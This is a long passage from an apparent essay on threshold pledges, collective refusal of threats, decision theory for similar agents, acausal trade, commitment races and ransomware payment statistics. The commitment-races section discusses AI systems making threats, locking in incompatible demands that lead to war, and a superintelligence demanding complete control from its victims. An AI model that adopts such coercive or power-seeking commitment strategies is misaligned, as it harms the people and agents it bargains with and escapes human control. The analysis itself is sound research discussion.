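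Cashman's result also requires that people be willing to appear in a group that only just reaches the threshold. With the same figures, his formulas give the following minimum values for different thresholds:

| Threshold | Needed to cover average losses and effort | Needed to accept being named at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.20 |
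| 90% | 0.53 | 0.10 |

A person has to meet both requirements, so the 70% threshold is the easiest of these to join. The 60% threshold is no better than an open letter. At 90%, the letter appears so rarely that most of the effort of signing it is wasted.

The secret list doesn't help if retaliation is just as heavy for a large group, or if the vanguard is already large enough to reach the threshold. It also works only if there is a vanguard that could reach the threshold alone under favourable conditions. Without one, nobody in a large population can expect their signature to matter, so it is always possible that nobody signs.

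People must trust the administrator as well. In the example with a 70% threshold, a 4% chance that the administrator will leak the names to the opponent is enough to cancel the advantage over an open letter. Some signatories may also be infiltrators who plan to withdraw their support when the letter appears. If a tenth of those outside the vanguard might do this, and the group needs 70% support to be safe, the threshold has to rise to about 76%.

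The 100 targets would do better never to publish the names of those who sign, because a threatener with the list could leave the signatories alone and threaten the rest. Cashman describes a *credible poll*, in which an administrator checks the signatures and publishes only the total. Such a poll would be enough to stop the threats.

### How high should the quota be?

A quota of 50 would be dangerous for the 100 targets, because the binding could take effect with too few refusers to stop the threats. A quota of 61 is just enough, but the threats may start again after a single refuser drops out. A higher quota allows for some dropouts but is harder to reach. In the next table, each target has a 70% chance of signing, and each signatory has a 10% chance of dropping out within a year.

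| Quota | Chance of reaching it | Chance that 60 or fewer remain after a year, if only the quota signed |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 70 | 55% | 16% |
| 80 | under 2% | under 0.1% |

The targets could avoid this choice by setting the quota at 61 and continuing to collect signatures after reaching it, though later signatories would have less reason to join.

Organizers often set the threshold too high. According to *Ask People to Vow to Resist*, more of these pledges fail than succeed. In 2007, the American anti-war group Code Pink asked people to promise to withhold part of their taxes once 100,000 had made the same promise. It got just over 2,000 pledges and dropped the campaign. The guide recommends asking supporters beforehand how many would sign, and setting a deadline so that a hopeless campaign ends quickly.

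The quota also affects who joins and whether they keep their promises. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (Flores and Han, 2024) simulates players on a grid who meet in groups of five. Each player can promise to contribute to a common fund, and the promises take effect only if enough of the five make one. Players can still break their promises, and can behave differently when too few have promised.

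Without fines for breaking a promise, thresholds other than three led to about as much cooperation as having no promises. At lower thresholds, only players who made no promises survived. Some of these contributed when the promises failed to take effect but exploited the others when the promises took effect. At higher thresholds, only players who made promises survived, and many broke their promises. At a threshold of three, both kinds survived, and those who contributed only under certain conditions had an advantage over those who never contributed.

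Strong fines changed this, making cooperation most common at thresholds of four and five, because most of the players who refused to contribute had made a promise and so had to pay. With weak fines, cooperation persisted in harder conditions at intermediate thresholds. When Flores and Han instead rewarded players for keeping their promises, cooperation was common at every threshold.

### When everyone has a veto

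Requiring everyone to join stops free riding, but it also lets each member hold out for better terms. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) models this with players who must all agree on how to divide a fixed sum. Before each round, each player can try to commit to rejecting any deal that gives it less than a certain share, but the commitment holds only with some probability. For example, a government may tell its voters that it will accept nothing less, then find that new facts give it an excuse to back down.

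If everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium in which all players make the most aggressive demands they can, each hoping that everyone else's commitment will fail. They reach a deal only in rounds when at most one commitment holds. If each commitment holds half the time, three players reach a deal in half of all rounds, five in 19%, and ten in about 1%.

Players can also settle on modest demands and agree at once, but only if commitments are likely enough to hold. Otherwise someone will demand more, hoping to take what becomes available when another player's commitment fails. The more players there are, the more reliable commitments must be to prevent this, so delay gets worse as the group grows.

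If the rule requires all but one player to agree, the delay disappears. The proposer can leave out whoever demands most, so the players compete to demand less.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by McEvoy and colleagues, in which groups of ten students reached agreement more often when all ten had to join than when six were enough. But those students could only join or decline, so they couldn't use a veto to bargain for a larger share. Unanimity therefore seems better suited to small groups with fixed terms than to large groups still negotiating their terms.

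Dropping unanimity has a price when outsiders benefit from the agreement, because the agents may then compete to be the one left out.

### An agreement that needs 270 votes

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is a real commitment with a threshold clause. In the United States, 538 electoral votes decide who becomes president, and most states give all of theirs to the candidate who won in that state. A state that joins the compact promises to give its votes to the winner of the national popular vote instead. The promise takes effect only when the members together have at least 270 electoral votes, a majority.

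In late November 2026, about 20 years after the campaign began, 18 states and the District of Columbia belonged to the compact. Together they had 222 electoral votes, 48 fewer than the compact needs to take effect, according to National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*. The total was 209 in 2024, according to CBS News' *Map shows where effort to replace Electoral College stands*, and Virginia brought it to 222, according to NPR's *Virginia joins a national effort* (2026).

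The clause has made it easy to join early, since a member keeps its old rules until the total reaches 270. Joining is a bigger decision for the last few states, because their signatures will change how the country elects its president. The most likely candidates are Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which have 61 electoral votes between them and which Democrats will fully control in 2027. They also have the closest presidential elections, and they would lose the influence this gives them. NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026) reports that Arizona's governor, who used to support the compact, has not said recently whether her state should join.

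A state that stays out can't keep its influence once the members control a majority, so free riding is not the problem here. But Pennsylvania and Michigan each have something close to a veto. The five candidate states have only 42 votes without Pennsylvania's 19, and only 46 without Michigan's 15. If either declines, the compact needs a state from outside this group, and no Republican-led state has joined so far.

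Even with 270 votes, the compact might not take effect. Some legal scholars think it needs the consent of Congress. It also applies to an election only if its members have 270 votes on July 20 of that year, so a withdrawal before then could suspend it. If all five candidate states joined, the total would be 283, and the compact could lose a small state and still have 270 votes, but it could not lose Pennsylvania or Michigan.

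### Buying off the members

An opponent can also act while targets are still signing a binding. To stop 61 of the 100 targets from signing, the threatener needs 40 to promise that they won't. Suppose it offers each of the 40 a discount of 1, so that they pay 9 instead of 10. A target that expects enough others to accept might as well take the discount, because the binding will fail anyway. If 40 accept, the threatener makes 860, compared with 900 without the discounts, and the targets lose a total of 960 when they could have lost nothing.

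A target that thinks its own signature will decide the matter won't sell it for so little. But the threatener could let 40 targets off completely and still make 540 from the other 60. In 1991, Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley analysed a similar tactic, in which a seller keeps a rival out of the market by signing exclusive contracts with just enough customers. Ilya Segal later studied such divide-and-conquer offers more generally.

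The higher the quota, the fewer targets the threatener has to buy. It needs 21 to block a quota of 80, but only one to block a rule requiring unanimity. A law against paying would make buying signatures pointless, but the targets would need a government willing to pass and enforce it.

### Punishing the first to join

An opponent may prefer to punish early members. *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2025) models activists who get chances to join a movement at random times, and an opponent who gets chances to punish them. The opponent can punish only a limited number of activists, chosen at random from those who have joined.

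Suppose the opponent can punish only one person, who then loses 20, and joining a large movement is worth at most 5. With two members, each has a one in two chance of being punished, so the expected loss is 10. With four members it is 5, and in a larger group joining can be worth the risk.

A fast opponent does better to wait than to punish the first person who joins. Punishing that person would use up its only punishment, and everyone else could then join safely. If it waits, the second person to join would expect to lose 10. The opponent will punish somebody only if the group is about to become too large to frighten. Each activist can work this out, so the group never grows beyond about four. If the movement is worth joining only with at least ten members, nobody joins.

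A slow opponent fails because the activists can build a large group before it reacts. An opponent also fails if everybody joins at once. When 100 people join together, the average loss from a single punishment is only 0.2 per person. So an opponent mainly needs to be quick if activists join one at a time, but it needs the resources to punish many people if they join simultaneously.

Threshold clauses let a group that recruits one member at a time act all at once. If the signatures are also secret, the opponent doesn't know whom to punish until the group is large. In Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model, punishers also wait until enough others have signalled, but their signals are public.

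*On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) is about a government that can crack down only once and can choose when. The government again has a reason to wait while the threat still deters people, which allows a protest to grow to a limited size. If protesters can't see how many have joined, the government may wait even longer to avoid revealing the number. The protest can then grow so large that a crackdown no longer deters anyone. Jehiel and Leduc suggest that a government in this position might do better to publish the number itself.

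The government in Jehiel and Leduc's model deters protests better if it can divide its resources among several crackdowns. It can also react more slowly if it can commit in advance to punishing particular people, much as Johnson's punishers could do more with a list. These results assume that people reason far ahead and are keener to join a large movement, though Jehiel and Leduc acknowledge some evidence that protesters stay at home when they expect others to go.

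### Trial periods

Commitments can also clash. In the game of chicken described earlier, each driver wants to be the first to commit to going straight. If both commit before hearing from the other, they crash.

A trial period, during which commitments are not yet final, can prevent this. One way to arrange it has three rules:

1. Every commitment becomes final only after a fixed period, say one minute.
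2. Before the minute is up, the driver submits a sealed decision to keep the commitment or withdraw it. Nobody can open it until the minute has passed.
3. A later commitment can depend on what happens to an earlier one, but an earlier one can't depend on a later one.

Suppose Alice commits to going straight, and Bob does the same one second later because he hasn't heard about her commitment. Bob can submit "I withdraw unless Alice does." If Alice keeps her commitment, Bob swerves and loses 1 instead of 100. The period has to be the same for everyone, or the drivers would race to finish it first. The decisions are sealed for a similar reason, since a driver who could prove early that she wouldn't withdraw would gain the same advantage as finishing first.

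The rules require a trusted system that records the time of each commitment, and they fail if the drivers can easily commit in another way. Bob might also keep his commitment anyway, to get a reputation for never backing down. But the delay at least gives the parties time to notice that their commitments conflict, which may not be obvious when there are many of them.

The 100 targets could add a trial month to their threshold clause, with the binding becoming final only if at least 61 signatories decide to stay. Signatories could then reverse a hasty decision, but the threatener would also have a month to persuade them to leave. If exactly 61 have signed and withdrawals are public, the threatener only has to persuade one of them, and it can check whether a signatory it bribed has left. If the decisions are sealed, a signatory could take the bribe and stay, so the threatener has less reason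 to offer one.

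## Does it help if agents reason alike?

The agreements in the last section need somebody to collect and count signatures. Agents that reason alike might not need such a person, because each can work out what the others will decide.

An agent's rule for choosing between actions determines whether this gives it a reason to join. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, restraint puts a burden of 3 on the agent that adopts it and gives both agents a benefit of 2. Suppose the two agents are exact copies that always make the same decision, though neither can influence the other.

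- *Causal decision theory* looks only at an action's effects. An agent can't affect what its copy does, so staying out is better, as before. Both copies stay out and get 0.
- *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action after which the agent would expect to do best, treating the choice itself as evidence. An agent that restrains itself can conclude that its copy has done the same, so it expects 1 instead of 0.
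- *Updateless decision theory*, as described earlier, compares policies chosen in advance. Both copies follow the same policy, and a policy of restraint gives each of them 1.

According to evidential and updateless decision theories, an agent that reasons like others should choose as if it were choosing for all of them. A defender of causal decision theory can object that the agent's choice is evidence of what the others choose but doesn't cause it, so each copy would still have got 1 more by staying out. But even an agent that follows causal decision theory would accept an offer to bind both copies beforehand.

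Restraint can be worthwhile even if the agents sometimes decide differently. If the other agent reaches the same decision with probability p, an evidential agent expects a payoff of 2p − 1 from restraint and 2(1 − p) from staying out, so it should restrain itself if p is above 75%.

### Deciding as a bloc

A *bloc* is a group of agents that always reach the same decision. When a bloc joins a binding, the adoption share rises by the size of the whole bloc.

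Suppose that 20 of the 100 targets already refuse to pay. The threshold is still 60%, so the threats continue.

| Decision | Targets refusing | Each bloc member loses | All targets together lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bloc pays | 20 | 10 | 1,200 |
| A bloc of 30 refuses | 50 | 20 | 1,500 |
| A bloc of 45 refuses | 65 | 0 | 0 |

No member of the bloc of 45 can pay and rely on the other 44 to refuse, because a member that decided to pay would be deciding for all of them. The same is true in the bloc of 30, but it has 11 too few members to stop the threats by refusing. Each member would lose an extra 10 if they refused, so they will pay if they know the numbers.

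A bloc may not know whether it is large enough. If it refuses, each member loses an extra 10 if the bloc is too small and saves 10 if it is large enough, so it should refuse if success is more likely than failure. A lone target needed much better odds, because its own refusal mattered only if exactly 60 others refused.

The members have to reason very much alike. If each of the 45 has a 10% chance of reaching a different conclusion from the rest, they bring the total to at least 61 only about 53% of the time. If that chance is 5%, they succeed about 93% of the time.

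Separate blocs can also fail to coordinate with one another. A bloc of 30 and a bloc of 15 could stop the threats together, but each should refuse only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to refuse. Relatedly, *Who's afraid of acausal trades* recommends updateless decision theory for exploiting coordination that already exists, but says the theory doesn't help to establish coordination, especially among agents that hadn't thought about one another.

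Blocs do better with a restraint whose benefits grow steadily. In the earlier example with 20 agents, restraint costs an agent 10 a year and brings every agent a benefit of 3. A lone agent loses 7 by restraining itself, but if a bloc of four restrains itself, each member gains 2, whatever the other 16 agents do. If the 20 agents form five blocs of four, every bloc restrains itself and each agent gains 50. The theory of stable coalitions predicted a coalition of only four agents. If the largest blocs have three members, each member would lose 1 by restraint, so nobody would adopt it.

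### Partners who never meet

*Acausal trade* is an exchange between agents who can model each other but can't interact. Stuart Armstrong's 2017 post *Acausal trade* describes a simple version. Each agent sits in a separate room, can act only there, and isn't sure that the others exist. It can give up some of its own utility to increase another agent's. An agent gives because it expects agents that reason as it does to give too.

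Armstrong works through a case with two agents in which giving gets steadily harder. Once the giver has raised the other agent's utility by x, a further small increase lowers the giver's own utility by x per unit. Raising the other's utility by g therefore lowers the giver's by g²/2.

If both agents are certain to exist, each gives 1, loses 0.5 by doing so, and comes out 0.5 ahead. Giving any more would lose each agent more than the extra it gets back. If each thinks the other exists with probability q, a policy of giving one more unit brings back only q on average, so each gives only q.

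| Chance that the other exists | Each gives | Cost of giving | Average amount received | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Halving the chance that a partner exists cuts the gain to a quarter. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease" because each participant can expect gifts from fewer others, and those others also give less.

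The effect is weaker if the agents know how many partners they have and each gift helps only one of them. An agent then gains 0.5 from each partner, so halving the number of partners only halves its gain. But if one gift can help several agents at once, having fewer participants again reduces both the number of gifts and the size of each. For example, if each gift helps every other participant equally, each agent gives 10 and gains 50 when there are ten others, but gives 5 and gains 12.5 when there are five.

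Most of the bindings in earlier sections benefit many agents at once, so they should lose strength in much the same way when members can adjust how much they contribute. Members of Barrett's treaties also contribute more as the group grows, and the larger contribution tempts them to leave. Agents that reason alike aren't tempted this way, because each expects the others to contribute less if it does.

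Armstrong lists several reasons why few agents might take part. Agents may be too unusual for others to guess what they want, they may disagree about what is fair, or their designers may have prevented them from trading this way. He thinks there could be enough possible agents for a lot of trade to happen anyway. But an agent can only imagine its partners, so it can easily be wrong about how many there are.

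### Racing to commit

Agents who want to trade must also agree on how to divide the gains. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they usually give in to credible threats themselves.

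Among such agents, whoever commits first can get most of what there is to divide, so each wants to commit early, before it has learned much about the others or thought carefully about what to demand. An agent counts as first if the other learns of its commitment, or predicts it, before deciding what to do, even if the agent actually commits later.

Two hasty commitments may turn out to be incompatible. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, but they define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

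The two solutions can give very different splits. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100, but Bob has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Alice 66.7 and Bob 33.3, because she could hope for twice as much as he could. If each insists on the solution that favours them, their demands add up to 116.7, and each sees the other as a bully.

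Reasoning alike should discourage this kind of race, because an agent that rushes to commit can expect a similar opponent to rush too. In the earlier game of chicken, committing to go straight beat tossing a coin only if the other driver swerved more than about 97.1% of the time. Committing early is therefore a mistake if the other driver is more than about 2.9% likely to make the same commitment.

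Yudkowsky replied under Kokotajlo's post that he doubted sensible agents would race. He thought races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. His own response to such an opponent is the randomized refusal described earlier. He said he had invented *timeless decision theory*, a close relative of updateless decision theory, because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who know all about each other must both defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

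Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, replied that the agents in a commitment race don't have this common knowledge when they choose their policies. Mutual cooperation is an obvious choice in a symmetric game, but an asymmetric game can have several outcomes that look fair, as when Alice and Bob divide the 100. He also doubted that all highly intelligent agents would adopt the same decision procedure, since well-informed people still disagree about which one is right.

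So similarity seems to help most where the fair outcome is already obvious. Another commenter, who had written early versions of updateless decision theory, was unsure whether commitment races have a solution even in theory. Yudkowsky agreed that they had a structural problem he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing what a solution should look like, without claiming to have derived one.

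### Exploiters can refuse to budge too

Kokotajlo was fairly hopeful in the discussion. An agent could follow a nearly absolute rule against letting others exploit it, even when giving in would have better consequences. People already have such rules, learned from their cultures or inherited through evolution. He argued that committing to exploit others works if most of them give way, but backfires if many resist. The exploiter then wastes its effort and gets into fights, and others may join forces against it.

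One reply was that exploiters can reason in the same way. An exploiter may fear losing bargaining power if it ever compromises, and so adopt its own nearly absolute rule against accepting a fair deal. Resistant agents and exploiters each count on the other side to adjust to their commitment.

In the earlier games, much depends on how many players there are of each type. In the $10 ultimatum game, suppose a fixed exploiter always demands $9, while a resistant player rejects anything less than $5. In chicken, a fixed exploiter always goes straight, while a resistant driver accepts a coin toss but never swerves for someone who has committed. Everyone else adjusts to the player they meet, exploiting those who yield and dealing fairly with those who resist.

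| Game | Fixed exploitation beats fair dealing if resistant players are below | Resistance beats yielding if fixed exploiters are below |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting $10 | 44% | 80% |
| Chicken | 2.9% | 2.9% |

In the first game, a player who yields gets only $1, so refusing loses little and is worthwhile even if most proposers are fixed exploiters. In chicken, a crash is so bad that a few exploiters can make it a mistake to commit to resisting, or a few resisters can make it a mistake to commit to exploiting. An agent's best choice in chicken therefore depends heavily on what it believes about the others before it meets them.

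Kokotajlo answered that exploitation means the exploiter benefits, so nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in to threats, though they can still harm it. The other commenter agreed, but pointed out that an exploiter might carry out a harmful threat because of a commitment that had looked advantageous when made. Both suspected that fair agents have some advantages over exploiters, but neither was sure these were enough to remove the problem.

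As Kokotajlo noted, updateless agents follow the policy that looks best given their beliefs when they become updateless. They therefore don't automatically favor fairness. They may commit to making threats if they believe at that point that many others will yield, or to giving in if they believe that others have already committed to making threats.

An agent could also refuse to find out what its opponent has committed to. A driver wearing a blindfold can't see that the other driver has thrown away the steering wheel, so throwing it away has no effect on him. But wearing a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, and two blindfolded drivers can still crash. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally proposed something similar, with an agent not simulating its opponent until it had made its own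 commitment. Within days, the essay's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still claimed that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from ending in disaster.

It may be easier to make clashes less harmful than to prevent them. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60% before seeing that the other has done the same. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. Roughly, the agents would reduce the damage from conflict but bargain as if the damage were unchanged.

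For example, two drivers might fit brakes that reduce the loss in a crash from 100 to 10, and promise to drive as if it were still 100. If they keep the promise, they crash no more often than before and lose less when they do. Without the promise, a driver would gain by committing to go straight as long as fewer than 20% of other drivers were resistant, rather than fewer than 2.9%, so there might be more crashes.

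### Farmers and bandits

People often summarize the updateless approach as "never give in to threats". One objection is that this advice assumes most agents coordinate.

Suppose bandits visit a valley of 100 farmers every autumn, demand part of the harvest, and burn the barns of those who refuse. The figures are the same as for the 100 targets, and the bandits can't tell the farmers apart. Five farmers follow updateless decision theory, and the rest always give in.

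If the five refuse, each loses 20 instead of 10, and the bandits come back next year because the other 95 still pay. The five may reason identically, but they are only 5% of the group. If they had chosen a policy in advance, knowing all this, they would have chosen to pay. The objection works against the slogan, but not against updateless decision theory, which recommends refusal only if a policy of refusing makes the threats sufficiently less likely.

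Refusal may make a difference even when few farmers refuse, if the refusers live in the same valley. Suppose there are ten such valleys and the bandits can learn what share of the farmers in each one refuse. Then 61 refusers in one valley can protect it, although they make up only 6.1% of all the farmers. If they were spread evenly across the ten valleys, they would protect nobody. Farmers who reason alike because they grew up together are likely to live in the same valley, so their refusals would be concentrated there.

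A defender of the policy can also point out that bandits come back. A refuser loses an extra 10 in each year that refusal fails and saves 10 in each year without bandits. If it takes three years to win over enough neighbours, the first refusers will break even after three years of peace. This defence is weaker if neighbours are unlikely to join them, and neighbours have little reason to join if all they see is refusers' barns being burned.

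In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a case in which refusal clearly makes a difference. Two people share an island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One has a bomb and forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. The victim can end this by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since the man with the bomb would then gain nothing by threatening him again.

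In Parfit's story, the man with the bomb later forgets that the victim's disposition has changed and demands a coconut. The victim refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the victim to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it. An updateless agent would disagree that the refusal was irrational, because it judges the refusal by the policy behind it. But even Parfit's case for acquiring the disposition depends on the man with the bomb being able to see it, and the bandits can't see which farmers have it.

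Farmers may also escape bandits without refusing to pay. In the discussion under his post, Kokotajlo observed that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most places. He credited governments, which suppress kidnappers and make the much milder demand that people pay taxes and obey the law or go to prison. The farmers' best hope may therefore be a binding commitment to enforce a ban on banditry, even if most of them would pay when threatened.

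The commenter he was answering found this comparison less reassuring. Rulers today can't take everything, because they need their subjects' labour and have to worry about revolt. A superintelligent exploiter might need neither labour nor consent, and could demand that its victims hand over complete control.

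## What happened when victims tried to refuse together?

Ransomware criminals, kidnappers and prosecutors all threaten many targets, and in each case people have proposed that the targets refuse together. The evidence is best for ransomware, because researchers can count some of the payments.

### What one payment costs everyone else

When criminals lock a company's files, the company compares the ransom with what it would lose by refusing, such as the expense of rebuilding its systems and the sales it would miss in the meantime. Nieuwesteeg and Faure (2023), in *The Uneasy Case for a Ransom Tax*, point out that this comparison leaves out the effect on everyone else, although each payment helps keep the criminals in business. The company can often even deduct the ransom from its taxes.

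Dey and Lahiri's *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks* models firms that face repeated attacks. In the model, the more firms that pay in one period, the more likely an attack on any firm is to succeed in the next.

Suppose 100 firms all pay when criminals attack them, and each payment raises every firm's expected loss in the next period by 0.5% of a ransom. One payment therefore adds half a ransom to the firms' combined expected losses in that period. Those losses are also payments, so they lead to more attacks in the following period, and so on. By Dey and Lahiri's formulas, a single payment eventually costs the firms a full ransom in total, of which the firm that paid bears only 1%.

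The next table keeps the total effect the same and changes the number of firms that share it.

| Firms | Share of later losses that falls on the payer | Firms pay if refusing would lose them more than | They would all be better off refusing if it lost them less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2 ransoms | 2 ransoms |
| 5 | 20% | 1.2 ransoms | 2 ransoms |
| 100 | 1% | 1.01 ransoms | 2 ransoms |

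If refusing would cost each of the 100 firms 1.5 times the ransom, they all pay, though a ban on paying would leave them better off. If refusing would cost each firm three times the ransom, a ban would do more harm than good.

In this model, attacks increase steadily with payments, so there is no threshold share at which they suddenly stop. A firm also has slightly more reason to refuse when many others pay, because each payment then leads to a longer chain of later payments. If there are five firms and each would lose 1.15 ransoms by refusing, three pay and two refuse. By contrast, in the earlier example with 100 targets, refusing became worthwhile only when almost enough others refused.

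Nieuwesteeg and Faure argue that the value of one refusal depends on the kind of attack. A single refusal can eliminate the attacker's income from an expensive attack on one company, such as the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline. But it hardly matters in an attack like the 2021 one on the software supplier Kaseya, which also hit Kaseya's customers and their customers.

An insurer with many clients has more reason to refuse to pay than any one of them, because some of the later attacks that paying encourages would hit its other clients. But Nieuwesteeg and Faure note that an insurer's pool of clients is often too small for it to get most of the benefit of refusing, and uninsured companies benefit without contributing.

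### Two kidnapping models

Cartwright and colleagues adapted two older models of kidnapping to ransomware. The first, by Reinhard Selten, concerns how much a criminal can demand. The victim may make a lower offer, but the lower it is, the more likely the criminal is to destroy the files in anger. The best demand is

D = W × a / ((1 + a)(1 − q))

where W is what the files are worth to the victim, a is the chance that the criminal destroys them if offered nothing, and q is the chance that the police catch him and return the ransom. If the files are worth 30, a is one half and the police never catch him, he demands 10.

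Anything that makes paying less useful reduces this demand. A backup that lowers the value of the locked files from 30 to 6 lowers the demand from 10 to 2. If victims think there is a 50% chance that paying won't get them working files, the demand falls from 10 to 5. And if dealing with a victim costs the criminal 1, he has no reason to attack anyone whose files are worth less than 3. A criminal therefore does best if he reliably restores the files of victims who pay and is harsh with those who refuse.

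The second model, by Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler, is about whether to spend money on protection. A criminal gains the ransom C if an attack succeeds and loses F if it fails. He stops attacking once the chance of failure reaches C / (C + F). With a ransom of 10 and a loss of 5, that is two thirds, the same as the threshold share of refusers when threats are free to make. If he loses only 0.1 from a failed attack, protection has to work 99% of the time. Cartwright and colleagues think ransomware is close to this case, since sending another fraudulent email costs almost nothing.

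Lapan and Sandler wrote about a government that faces hostage-takers again and again. Like the single firm in the table, such a government suffers the later consequences of its concessions, so it has a reason to refuse. A company that expects only one attack has no such reason, so a criminal won't believe its threat to refuse a ransom smaller than its loss.

### Asking people not to pay

In a working version of *Coping with Digital Extortion*, Chen, Wang and Lang tested whether an appeal could change this. They recruited people online and put them in groups of one attacker and two defenders, who played together for 30 rounds.

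Each defender had data worth 100 and could spend 30 on security, which lowered the chance of a successful attack from 80% to 30%. The attacker could attack one defender and name a ransom, or stay out and receive 40. A defender who refused to pay after a successful attack lost the data.

When it was time to pay, some groups saw the message "You should not pay the attacker to discourage him from attacking in the future." Others learned that defenders in an earlier session had refused to pay 62% of the time. There were 20 to 22 groups of each kind.

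| Message | Attacked defenders who paid | Average ransom | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 66 | 50.2% |
| They should not pay | 31.9% | 53 | 39.4% |
| 62% refused earlier | 47.5% | 58 | 41.7% |

Telling people what they should do reduced payments, while telling them what others had done had no clear effect. Attackers responded to both messages by asking for less. The number of attacks also fell, but the drop was so small that it may have been due to chance.

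The experiment is unusual because every value in the threshold formula is known. At a ransom of 66, attacking an unprotected defender earns more than staying out only if at least 76% of victims pay, so the threshold share of refusers is about 24%. Around half refused even without a message. On these averages, an attack earned about 26, compared with 40 for staying out, yet attackers attacked in half of all rounds.

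Attacking may have been profitable in some groups, even though it wasn't on average. But many attackers probably weren't maximizing their earnings, perhaps because staying out for 30 rounds is dull. Real criminals have more at stake, so this is only weak evidence that refusal fails against them.

Chen and colleagues also tried a fine of 15 for paying a ransom. Attackers lowered their demands, as Schelling's blackmailer would, and neither the share of defenders who paid nor the share of rounds with an attack changed significantly. Letting the two defenders chat didn't reduce payments either. They could have agreed to refuse together, but only about 4% of their messages mentioned the ransom.

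### Fewer payments and more attacks

Outside the laboratory, many more ransomware victims now seem to refuse to pay. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimates that 78.9% of victims paid in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

Criminals claimed 50% more attacks in 2025, even as payments fell. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments that year and expects the total to reach $900 million as it identifies more. The 2024 total grew in the same way, from $813 million to $892 million.

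For every 100 attacks in 2024 there were 150 in 2025, but the number of victims who paid fell from about 64 to 43. The criminals' total income hardly changed, but their income per claimed attack fell by at least a third.

This is consistent with the threshold model. Galinkin estimated in 2021 that attackers would break even with fewer than 5% of victims paying. If that is still roughly right, attacks remain profitable until more than 95% of victims refuse, and a 71% refusal rate is far too low.

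It is harder to square with the idea that criminals give up one by one as payments fall. If nothing else had changed, there should have been fewer attacks in 2025. Several other things may explain the increase:

- Criminals may have attacked more often, or demanded more, to make up for lost income. Computing reports that the median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000.
- Criminals may have attacked more victims who had little reason to pay. More attacks would then have caused the lower payment rate, and not the reverse.
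- The attack figures are claims by criminals, who have reason to exaggerate. If Chainalysis divides payments by these claims, false ones would make attacks look more common and payment look rarer.

Other counts of how many victims pay give different results. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, reported in *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) that 23% of its clients paid in the third quarter of 2025. The share reached another record low in the second quarter of 2026, according to the company's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Among victims whose data criminals had stolen but not locked, the share who paid fell from 19% to 15% between those two quarters.

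But the security company Sophos found no such fall. In its *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of victims with locked data had paid, close to the average of the previous four years. Sophos leaves out cases of theft alone, where fewer victims pay, but that can't explain the whole gap, because Coveware confirmed that criminals had locked data in nearly nine out of ten of its 2025 cases. Coveware's clients have also hired experts who generally advise against paying, so they probably refuse more often than most victims.

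### Did these victims bind themselves?

Most of the refusals don't seem to result from a binding commitment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that Chainalysis attributes the decline to better responses to attacks and closer attention from regulators. A company that can restore its own files refuses because it has little to gain by paying.

Victims have also learned to distrust the criminals. When police took over the systems of the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, they found stolen data that the group had promised to delete. After an attack on the software company Klue in June 2026, somebody reportedly paid to have its customers' data deleted, but another criminal group had kept samples. In Selten's model, such broken promises lower the ransom a criminal can get. Coveware believes they are one reason fewer victims pay.

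Coveware says it is becoming standard for companies whose data has been stolen to start from the position that they won't pay. This is the nearest thing to a binding commitment, but a company can still change its mind.

The criminals have adapted too. When better backups led more victims to refuse, attackers began stealing data as well as locking it, so victims with backups still had something to lose. Some now target larger companies, which are harder to break into. The Medusa group offered a BBC employee 15% of any ransom in return for access through his work computer. Coveware thinks this shows that shrinking profits are forcing criminals to spend more on each attack. If so, the share of victims who must refuse to make attacks unprofitable is falling.

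Researchers have estimated what share of ransomware victims refuse to pay and how much the others pay. They don't know what an attack costs the criminals, which they would need to calculate the threshold, or how much more a victim loses by refusing. Sophos puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million, excluding any ransom, but victims who pay also have recovery costs.

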